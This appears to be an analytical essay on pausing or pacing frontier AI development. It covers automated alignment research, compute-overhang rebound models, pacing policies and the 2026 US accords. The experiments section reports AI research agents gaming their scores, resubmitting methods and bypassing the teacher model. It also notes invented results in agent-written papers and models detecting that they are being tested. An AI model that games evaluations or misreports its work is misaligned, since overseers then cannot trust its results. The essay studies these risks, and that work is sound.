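Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a typical version of the plan. Developers first build AI agents that can write code, run experiments and test other models. They then confirm that these agents are not "scheming", or pursuing a hidden goal. Next, the agents help human researchers align a slightly more capable generation and collect evidence that it is safe. If the evidence is good enough, developers use the new generation to help with the one after it. Humans hand over more of the work each time, and eventually the agents take primary responsibility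 for it.

For this plan to work, the first agents must be trustworthy, or their supervisors must at least be able to get honest work out of them. Each new generation must be close enough to the last that the existing agents can solve its problems, and somebody must correctly judge whether it is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, think the plan could fail because that judgment is wrong, even if every agent is trying to help.

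Their argument depends on how easily people can check different kinds of work. Experts can agree on whether a proof is valid or a program runs, but they have much more difficulty judging whether a model that behaves honestly in a thousand tests will still be honest when it has real power, and human judgement here may be consistently wrong. Capability researchers mostly avoid this problem because they can usually measure what they are trying to improve.

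Judging how to combine the evidence is also difficult. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing each of three safety tests. If the tests are independent, it has a 0.1% chance of passing all of them. If instead half of each test's failures to catch the model come from one shared flaw, such as the model recognising that it is being tested, the chance of passing all three is about 5%, or fifty times as high. AI systems doing safety research are especially likely to share blind spots if they share training, and they could produce far more evidence than people could check for shared flaws.

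Humans would do most of this judging at first. They would choose the research directions, decide whether results apply outside the laboratory and assemble the overall case for safety. Later, the agents would invent new methods and write more of the safety case, while people assessed the results much as a funding body assesses the work it has paid for. By then reviewers might be unable to follow some of the arguments. Training also rewards work that people approve of, so the remaining mistakes would tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Some might be mistakes no human would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested.

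Scientists have often recovered from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an "aether", until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers might not get that chance, because an error could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone noticed. Bowkis and colleagues see two possible remedies. Developers could train agents on work that people can check and hope the skill carries over to work that people can't check, or they could break a difficult judgement into parts that people can check. Neither is ready, and the second doesn't yet solve the problem of shared errors.

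Scher and colleagues think the plan to use AI to solve alignment is circular. Early AI systems may be too weak to solve alignment quickly, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous if nobody has aligned them. They accept that the plan might work with much more caution than the field now shows, but call relying on it an irresponsible gamble. Supporters can reply that an AI might be good at alignment research while still too weak to escape its supervisors, and that people can often recognise a good solution they couldn't have found. Whether such a system can exist is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one alignment problem to another.

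Christiano's position suggests that a lot may depend on what safety researchers would do with more time. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of success, and Patel summarizes the hope as being that AI systems will find the solution while AI research is accelerating. Several uncertain approaches could still be promising together. If four approaches each had an independent 40% chance of working, there would be an 87% chance that at least one worked. But most current approaches involve similar models and tests, so they might fail together. Developers would also have to know which approach had worked.

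### Can AI do alignment research yet?

Two experiments in 2026 gave the plan its best support so far. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports an April trial of "weak-to-strong" supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, much as humans might one day have to supervise AI more capable than themselves. A method scores 0 if the stronger model only matches its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

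Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on new tasks, scoring 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse.

When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, with its normal training infrastructure, it found no statistically significant improvement. The company tested only one idea, with a simple scoring method, so this is weak evidence that the approach can't scale. But it shows why a near-perfect result on small models may mean much less than it seems to. Some of the agents also cheated. One ignored the teacher and told the student to choose the most common answer to a math problem.

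The second experiment tested more realistic faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to correct ten such faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Each proposed method had about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and a separate evaluator kept one test hidden from the agents.

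Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. The best methods also improved results on the hidden tests and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents found a better method for each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

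This comparison favours the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the results, while each agent team's best score came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea, which suggests that they already need little guidance when the goal is a clear score.

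Chen and colleagues also tried something close to the automation plan. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. With only about 2,400 training examples, the corrected model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is impressive, but Sonnet 5 was working directly to raise the score used in the comparison, and the two models were only two points apart on a general index of capability. The result therefore gives little evidence about whether a model could align a successor far more capable than itself.

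Agents do much worse when the research has no score to aim for. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the experts who graded their work clearly rejected it. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) covers three leading agents in 13 areas of computer science and identifies experimental rigour as their greatest weakness, with some papers containing invented results. In the alignment experiment, monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. But Chen and colleagues point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that agents can't improve a score for a fault that nobody knows how to measure.

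They also expect progress to slow as the problems get harder. Some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so testing each fix would take a long time. If each test took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks to test 150 fixes. Adding agents could shorten the total time, but each test would still take a week. Capabilities might then advance faster than alignment, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. This gives supporters of automated research a reason to want more time too.

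### What research could continue during a halt?

The effect on safety research depends on what the halt covers. The table is based on a halt in which companies may keep using and studying existing models but may not train more capable ones.

| Research | During a halt |
|---|---|
| Looking inside existing models and testing their behaviour | Continues |
| Correcting faults in existing models | Continues if the rules allow retraining |
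| Theory, and methods for supervising AI | Continues |
| Using AI agents as researchers | Continues with agents at about today's level |
| Testing whether a method works on a more capable generation | Stops |
| Studying faults that appear only in stronger models | Stops |

Most of the August experiment could have taken place under a strict halt. Each training run used less than a thousandth of the compute that would require monitoring under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues. But the treaty would also restrict research into better AI algorithms, which could be hard to separate from safety research. Belrose considers alignment and capability research almost inseparable, since a method that makes a model follow instructions also makes it more useful. She expects safety research to slow down substantially if researchers need government approval for each project.

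Researchers could partly make up for the lack of a new generation of models by developing a method on an older model and testing whether it still works on the best existing one. Such tests would have exposed the weakness of the April method before anyone relied on it. They can't reveal a fault that no existing model has, so the first training run after a halt would still carry unknown risks. The automation plan depends on each new model being only slightly more capable than the last, so a jump in capabilities as soon as the halt ended would put the plan at risk.

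## Would progress rebound after a pause?

A one-year halt may postpone dangerous AI by less than a year. If companies keep buying chips and improving their methods while the law forbids training stronger models, they can make up some of the lost time when the ban ends. Opponents of a pause expect this rebound to cancel much of the delay and to replace several small advances with one large one. The size of the rebound would depend on what the halt covers, how suddenly it ends, and how much improving methods depends on having more chips.

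### How an overhang builds up

Suppose governments forbid any training run larger than the biggest so far. Chip factories keep working, and companies fill new data centres with chips to serve customers. Researchers keep looking for better methods in small experiments, possibly with more chips than before, since no large run is using them. Each improvement reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. When the ban ends, a company can switch chips from serving customers to training, apply everything it has learned, and build a model far more capable than its last one. The unused capacity for such a jump is called the compute overhang.

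*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses an estimate that the compute behind notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. Suppose the supply of chips kept growing at that rate during a pause, and better methods halved the compute needed for the same performance each year (a round figure chosen for illustration). Effective compute counts both chips and methods. The table shows how much more of it a company could put into its first model after a two-year halt.

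| What the halt stops | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 17-fold | 4-fold | 67-fold |
| Large runs and research on methods | 17-fold | None | 17-fold |
| Large runs and growth in chips | None | 4-fold | 4-fold |
| All three | None | None | None |

Without a halt, companies would have made the same 67-fold gain over two years and several models, and researchers could have studied each model before the next one arrived. After a halt that covered only large training runs, the whole gain could come in a single model.

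AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* gives two conditions for rapid progress after a pause. Someone must suddenly reverse the policy or evade it (with a secret programme, for example), and progress must be able to catch up with where it would otherwise have been. Governments can avoid a sudden reversal by raising the limit in stages, as Finke suggests. Catching up may be slow if companies need to build intermediate models to learn how to build later ones.

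Even a strict pause would let some progress accumulate. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) is a temporary pause in which companies must spend all their compute on serving existing models to customers, so they could not train a frontier model. But they might generate training data in advance and store it, and their human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

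### Karnofsky's partial pause

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky (2023) explained why someone could want a pause and still hesitate to campaign for one. Holden Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy at the time, disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in the company. If everyone had shared his view of the risks, he wrote, the world would have stopped improving general AI capabilities, producing the hardware most useful for large training runs, and researching algorithms that could contribute significantly to stronger models. Development would resume in small steps, each taken only when it was clear how to proceed with negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought it plausible that the pauses and steps should go on for decades.

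He feared that campaigners would win something weaker, such as a temporary ban on large training runs that didn't restrict hardware, algorithms or "post-training" (improving a finished model without repeating the expensive original run). The ban might collapse because companies found a way of scaling that its wording didn't cover, because governments accepted safeguards that looked good but weren't sufficient, or because people decided that the advocates had raised a false alarm. Progress could then be "much faster than the default", with a more intense international race.

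Yet Karnofsky thought a partial pause would probably be good if the US Congress banned training runs larger than any existing ones, with broad public support, and intended to keep the ban until scientists could convincingly limit the risk. He thought so even if the law did nothing about chips or algorithms, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the danger. He thought a similar pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to overturn it. He had low confidence in both judgements.

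Both policies let chips and methods accumulate, so the size of the overhang can't explain why he favoured the law over the executive order. The law would be harder to reverse and might lead to something stronger, while the order would probably end suddenly with nothing to replace it. His warning is therefore mostly about halts with weak support, and an advocate can accept it and still press for legislation.

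Extending a halt to chips would make the rebound much smaller, but it would also make the halt harder to achieve politically. One reader of Karnofsky's essay estimated that a hardware halt of more than ten years would effectively dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, and doubted that the public would support it. Another replied that the damage would depend on the details of the halt, since chip companies could develop and sell chips with built-in monitoring.

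### How much of the delay would last?

Gan derives how far a pause postpones later milestones when compute keeps growing. Let a company's research capacity, meaning the amount of research it can do per year, start at 1 and grow at a constant rate g. At time t it is exp(gt), where exp is the exponential function. The total research done by time t is the area under this curve:

(exp(gt) − 1) ÷ g

Reaching a milestone takes a fixed total. If the company stops at time z for a length of time d, it loses the research it would have done between z and z + d:

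(exp(g(z + d)) − exp(gz)) ÷ g = exp(gz) × (exp(gd) − 1) ÷ g

It must make this up before it reaches any later milestone. A milestone due at t therefore arrives at a later time t′, where

exp(gt′) = exp(gt) + exp(gz) × (exp(gd) − 1)

If g = 1 per year, capacity grows about 2.7-fold annually. For a six-month pause that starts after one year, the last term is 2.718 × 0.649, or 1.763. For a milestone due at year 2, exp(2) is 7.389 and the sum is 9.152. Its natural logarithm is 2.214, so the milestone arrives 0.214 years late, or about 2.6 months.

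| Milestone originally due | New arrival | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the pause begins | 18 months | 6 months |
| 18 months | 22 months | 4 months |
| 24 months | 26.6 months | 2.6 months |
| 36 months | 37 months | 1 month |
| 48 months | 48.4 months | 12 days |

The delay shrinks because capacity grows, so six months of research missed in the second year takes much less time to do in the fourth. When capacity grows more slowly, the delay shrinks less. At g = 0.5, the milestone due at year 2 slips 3.8 months, and if capacity didn't grow at all, every later milestone would slip the full six months. In Gan's main scenario, compute doubles every six months, but research speed rises only with the square root of compute. A 12-month pause at the start postpones the final milestone by 5.2 months.

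The formula remains valid when better AI speeds up AI research, provided that the speed-up depends only on the level of capability the company has reached. Gan makes several other assumptions:

- Compute grows at the same rate whether or not there is a pause.
- The company does no capability research during the pause, and afterwards returns to its usual share of compute for research.
- The pause produces no knowledge, so researchers find neither better training methods nor better safeguards.

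The first assumption probably exaggerates the rebound, because companies forbidden to train bigger models would have less reason to buy chips. The third leaves out any better training methods that researchers find during the pause, which would make the rebound larger. The formula therefore reasonably describes the rebound from chips, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the total rebound.

### Could the rebound itself be dangerous?

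Gan divides the danger into two parts. The first comes from operating a given model and grows with every month people use it. The second comes from moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows, and it depends on how far capability advances. In Gan's model, a pause changes only how long companies spend at each level of capability, because the total advance stays the same.

In the example above, the pause could raise or lower total risk. It adds six months with the year-1 model, but the company then takes 19 months instead of 24 to reach the year-3 milestone, which removes five months with more capable models. Suppose the year-1 model carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each month, and the models in the removed months average 0.5%. The pause then adds about 0.6 percentage points of risk and removes 2.5. If the year-1 model were already as dangerous as the later ones, at 0.5% a month,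 the pause would add 3 points and remove 2.5.

In Gan's scenario, full-speed development carries a 75% risk, and a 12-month pause at the beginning lowers it by 4.7 points even though nobody learns anything from the pause. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the company then spends a year with a model that is already very dangerous. This is an argument against pausing at the last moment only if one expects safety researchers to achieve nothing during the pause.

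If safety research during the pause does achieve something, the rebound matters much less than the results of that research. In the same scenario, suppose safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, and the company moves its research compute to safety for 12 months. If it then resumes its original path a year late, the risk falls from 75% to 15%. If a similar pause begins six weeks later and the company then uses its extra chips to catch up, the risk is 20%. Catching up adds at most about 5 points of risk, compared with the 60-point reduction from the first pause. These figures show only how the two effects compare if those judgements are right.

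Gan's result for a pause without learning also holds only if speed itself does no harm. If moving through the levels twice as fast more than doubles the monthly danger of each advance, a rapid catch-up adds risk. This might happen because testers and governments would have less time to react to each model. The AI Futures Project wants a pause but warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could cause a very fast takeoff when the agreement ended.

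*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) focuses on a "critical window", the range of capabilities in which efforts to reduce risk achieve most. Pausing and restarting before that window may leave people with no more time inside it, or even less. In the worked example, a window running from the year-2 to the year-3 milestone shrinks from 12 months to 10.4. Gan counts the lost 1.6 months as less exposure to dangerous models, while the essay counts them as lost opportunities to study those models. Which matters more depends on how much researchers would learn in that time. The essay recommends a limit that rises over time at an adjustable rate, which would also avoid a sudden end.

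A rebound should ease the fear that a pause would hand the lead to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China and argues that it may lose little or no speed overall by slowing down, because more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments. In Gan's scenario, a company that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, since its total has quadrupled in the meantime. But the milestone just after the pause still arrives a full year late, and a rival could overtake the company before it catches up. Someone who dismisses a pause because progress would rebound can't also assume that the pausing country would stay behind by the full length of the pause.

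### Measures that slow progress without stopping it

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, the policy writer Leicht (2026) calls it a blunder to halt AI development and later resume in a worse position. He thinks pacing is different because governments could adjust the speed of development to what institutions can handle. How much delay pacing would produce depends on the measure.

Lifland gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates for two waiting periods, the one Amodei proposes and the shorter one Anthropic has adopted. The estimates cover full automation of AI research and a later milestone, AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

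| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, kept throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

For the longer period, the project generously assumed that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model.

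The delay from a single pause shrinks with time, but the delay from a waiting period grows between these two milestones because companies have to work with an older assistant at every stage. The faster AI is improving, the weaker a two-month-old model is compared with the newest one, so a waiting period has the most effect when progress is fastest. Someone who doubts that AI will greatly accelerate its own development therefore has little to lose by accepting a waiting period.

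Anthropic's six-week delay to one pretraining run has a far smaller effect. The project estimates it at two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data.) Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so the company had better methods to use when the run began. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may therefore lose its place in the race even if the delay hardly changes when the world gets dangerous AI. Anthropic said the delay was meant to secure its models and improve their alignment, and six weeks may have been enough for some of that work.

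A cap on research compute limits the share of a company's chips that it may use to make AI more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) apply the cap to experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running AI systems that help with either. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute used for this work from 64% to about 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (rapid progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think a year probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to arrange something more durable.

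*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that a compute cap slows progress at once, while delaying the use of new models for research slows it more in the long run. Lifland and a colleague, who wrote the post, would combine the two if politics allowed. The AI Futures Project had already noted in August that fixed caps add most of their extra time at fairly low levels of capability, when it is least valuable.

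In Gan's model, the risk of catastrophe also depends on what companies do with the compute they free. Cutting research from 50% of compute to 7.7% lengthens the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, this raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because companies spend longer with every model, including the most dangerous. If a quarter of compute goes to safety research that is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, the risk falls by about 59 points.

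A cap also creates an overhang, because a company could return the chips serving customers to research when the cap ended. In Larsen and Dean's example, going from 15% back to 64% would increase research compute more than fourfold, possibly within days. The Institute for Progress (IFP) proposes moving compute and staff away from automated AI research only if that research passes a threshold of severe risk. This avoids slowing AI down unnecessarily, but the same problem would arise when the restriction ended.

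### Do better methods depend on more chips?

If researchers can improve their methods without more compute, ideas will accumulate even under a treaty that freezes the supply of chips. If they can't, the freeze would stop most progress and leave few new ideas to drive a rebound.

Much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas may come from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run could account for most of the progress in algorithms between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer used in today's language models. The other, Chinchilla scaling, was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. A company that already has these methods gains more from them just by training a bigger model.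 The paper's finding rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by testing known methods on a small model. Methods that depended on large amounts of compute did nothing for the small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every size. The most important advances tended to be the compute-dependent ones. Researchers restricted to small experiments might therefore discard an excellent idea because it didn't work at that scale.

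Peter Barnett (2025) is less optimistic about restrictions, concluding in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. (Matthew Barnett, who took part in the 2023 debate, is a different person.) Peter Barnett listed 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute their inventors had needed. Half would have been possible even if nobody could use more than eight H100 chips, or more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

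These findings are compatible because half of the innovations need not provide half of the progress. If the other 18 include the most valuable ones, a strict limit could leave researchers with many small improvements and few large ones. Barnett also counted the compute that inventors used when nobody restricted it. Some might have managed with less, which would make limits even less effective.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that halving the growth of compute would also halve the growth of AI's "time horizon", the length of task that AI systems can complete. This follows from the model's assumptions, one of which is that algorithmic progress comes from compute spent on experiments. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is open to dispute and rules out a software-only singularity in advance, so the model can't settle whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is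 right about research on a fixed stock of chips.

More recent evidence comes from the acceleration at Anthropic, about 80% of which METR tentatively attributed to AI assistance. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to give them proportionally more chips for experiments. Accounting for these extra chips reduces AI's share to less than half. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli's argument is about research compute. He infers the extra chips from Anthropic's incentives, so data on how the company actually divided its chips could overturn his argument.

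Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Ten times as much labour with the same chips makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. The same formula gives a rough estimate of the rebound after a compute cap is lifted. If a company kept the same researchers but raised the share of its compute used for research from 15% to 64%, progress would become 1.9 times as fast. If AI systems running on those chips did all the research, labour would grow with the compute and progress would become 4.3 times as fast. Automation could therefore make it riskier to lift a cap suddenly.

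On balance, the evidence suggests that chips would cause most of a rebound and research on small numbers of chips would add less. This conclusion is tentative because all the historical data come from years when compute was growing rapidly, and the 2026 tests of AI agents don't show what a thousand times as many agents would discover from small experiments.

### What would show how large the rebound is?

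A slowdown in data centre construction would help test whether AI methods can keep improving without rapid growth in compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) predicted such a slowdown, because larger projects take longer to build and investors want to see returns before they spend more. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, expect one after a fall in share prices that wiped out about $3 trillion in November. If compute growth halves but methods keep improving as fast as before, ideas can accumulate without more chips, and even a treaty that froze the chip supply would leave a substantial overhang. If methods also improve about half as fast, there would be little rebound after such a treaty. Analysts would need to allow for AI doing more of the research in the same period, which could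 hide the effect of having fewer new chips.

Some commentators blamed that fall in share prices on the prospect of AI regulation after the midterm elections. MacCarthy and Klaus reply that AI shares were already falling because investors doubted that revenue would justify the spending. They cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner of $7 trillion in investment through 2030 against $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If investors do withdraw when they expect regulation, a halt would itself slow chip purchases, and Gan's formula would overstate the rebound. Chip orders in the months after a government announced a halt would directly test this.

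Anthropic's delayed model is a smaller experiment. If the model is as capable at release as the company's earlier trend predicted for that date, Anthropic has made up the lost time, whereas if it is about six weeks behind the trend, the delay has persisted. One model can't settle the question, because reasonable analyses of Anthropic's recent scores give widely different estimates of how fast the company is progressing. Longer delays at several companies would be much more informative.

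During a halt, inspectors could measure the overhang directly by comparing the largest training run each company could start within three months with the legal limit. If a company could manage only twice the limit, lifting the limit would allow only a small jump in the size of its training runs. If it could manage fifty times the limit, governments would have good reason to raise the limit in small steps.

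## Could governments be persuaded to halt AI development?

Many incrementalists think no government will adopt even a carefully designed halt, and that asking for one does harm. People who want to influence AI policy have limited time, credibility and access to officials. Asking a senator for a halt takes time away from working on a testing law that might pass, and a senator who finds the request absurd may refuse another meeting.

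Pause advocates reply that the chance of a halt depends partly on who asks for it. Politicians can easily ignore a few activists, but would find it harder to ignore the people who run the companies that would have to stop. Amodei makes a pause a little less feasible by calling it infeasible, because legislators who hear this from the head of a frontier company have less reason to try.

Supporters of a late pause also need somebody to campaign early. A government that wanted to stop AI development in 2028 would need a law, a way to check compliance and, for a treaty, a foreign partner that had already spent time on the idea. Officials are unlikely to produce all this in the few weeks after an alarming test result. But this is a better argument for demanding preparations, as the company employees' July statement did, than for demanding an immediate halt.

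### A belief that can make itself true

The very worried person in the earlier example would campaign for a halt only if the campaign had more than about a 9% chance of success. Suppose a thousand influential people have the same threshold, and the campaign has a 2% chance without them and a 15% chance with all of them. They will all stay out if they expect the others to stay out, and all join if they expect the others to join, so either expectation would prove correct.

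The small campaign's failure is almost no evidence about the 15% figure, because nobody has seen what happens when all thousand people ask. Private interviews wouldn't settle it either, since each person's answer depends on what they expect the others to do. Confident claims that a halt is or isn't feasible therefore deserve suspicion.

However, if the campaign had only a 5% chance of success even with everyone's help, these people would be right to stay out regardless of what they believed about each other. Some obstacles also don't depend on what AI experts think. The US Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a presidential veto, and a formal treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, and Kokotajlo expects superintelligence to exist by then.

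### What happened when a company head asked

Amodei's September essay partly tested whether it matters who asks, although he asked for slower progress, not a halt. Altman, Hassabis and Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, publicly backed him. 母 (2026), in *为AI要不要踩刹车吵翻天*, describes the response in China's press and calls the agreement among competitors rare.

Their support was less solid than it looked. Musk wrote that Amodei was "right", and a few days later called a post by Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, "cool". Zuckerberg had argued that each company could set its own safe pace, because people won't use AI agents that don't do as they ask. Altman soon added that a company's safety commitments shouldn't depend on what others do, and that he believed the industry could manage the risks. He said the industry should slow down or stop if it couldn't keep alignment and security ahead of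 capabilities.

Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia and would lose sales in a halt, was the strongest critic in the industry. He wanted companies to move ahead as fast as possible and saw no need for new safety laws. But he also said a company should pause if it felt it was losing control or its product was unsafe. So Huang and Altman both accept that a company should sometimes stop. They disagree with pause advocates mainly about who should decide and how much evidence of danger should be required.

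The investor Michael Burry attributed the sudden agreement to commercial self-interest. He argued that a slowdown protects established companies from competitors, and that talk of dangerously powerful products is good publicity before a sale of shares. Such motives don't disprove the danger, and Amodei's plan would restrict Anthropic too, but officials who suspect a commercial trick are less likely to act.

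Trump rejected even the moderate request. On 14 September he told Huang by phone that the idea of AI taking over the world was a hoax. According to TechRadar, he told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted "to keep it that way", and blamed "very negative forces" for the growing opposition to AI.

Trump has changed his AI policy before. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, he revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had placed requirements on developers. Seventeen months later, he signed an order creating a government review of frontier models before their release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. A forecaster in early 2025 might reasonably have called this politically impossible. But the new review is voluntary, so the reversal is better evidence that Trump will accept light oversight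 than that he could be persuaded to impose a halt.

### What the official documents require

Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so despite the accord's name, the signatories made no special promise about AI that surpasses humans.

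Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. Companies should monitor the capabilities and alignment of frontier models during training and use, and make sure that the models don't break into computer systems.
2. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls.
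4. An independent committee of the board should oversee all this work and receive the auditors' reports.

None of these layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or requires it to stop. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and the text leaves open the possibility that the measures will become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI firms should police themselves.

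The other official commitment came from President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the two governments' wording. The United States and China established a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due in November, and agreed to create "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The published commitments don't define an incident or require either government to report one.

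| Document | Who made the commitment | Substance | Penalty for ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, June 2026 | US government | Voluntary review of frontier models before release | None for a company that declines |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight | No legal penalty |
| US–China agreement, September 2026 | Both governments | Talks about AI and a channel for incidents | None stated |

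People read the accord very differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation that leaves some questions unanswered. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still decide how far their own oversight should go. This matters most for outside audits, since an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show can't verify much. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have employee-like access, which the accord doesn't promise.

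Incrementalists can point out that six rivals accepted the principle of outside audits 17 days after Amodei's essay appeared, which is more than any campaign for a halt has won from them. However, Amodei wants binding legislation, and Trump agreed only to self-policing. A law that let the government block a training run would need approval from the same Congress and president as a halt. The useful comparison is therefore between the chance of a halt and the chance of binding limits on speed. The accord is not evidence about either, except that it shows Trump preferred to go no further than self-policing in September.

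The agreement with China is similarly modest. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could keep problems from escalating. The Cold War hotline suggests that such a step is a poor guide to what will follow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests less than two months later, but they didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972, and a nine-year wait would be far too long on most of the timelines in this debate.

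### How China responded

The Chinese government's first reaction to the proposed slowdown was hostile. TechRadar reports that the government called the proposal "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

The charge has some basis in Amodei's words. He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and his plan combines talks with continued limits on selling China advanced chips. Beijing could easily see this as a plan to keep America ahead while everyone slows down. Chinese rejection of that plan is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to a treaty with equal limits on both countries.

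Less than two weeks later, China agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that officials had discussed early warnings of AI threats at meetings in New York before the summit. Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, but in Washington Xi said that the technology must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi's statement doesn't commit China to anything, but it gives negotiators a principle to start from.

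Some leading Chinese scientists want much stronger limits. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers signed a statement of red lines, including one against AI systems that copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who won the Turing Award, signed it and later signed the superintelligence statement. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement is therefore close to a limit that prominent Chinese researchers had already endorsed, though their support doesn't show that the Chinese government would accept it.

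Other governments have been more receptive. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), the Future of Life Institute welcomes calls at the United Nations for pacing and coordination, but asks for practical solutions. These governments can press for a treaty and help write it, but they can't halt frontier AI development by themselves, because the leading companies are in the United States and China.

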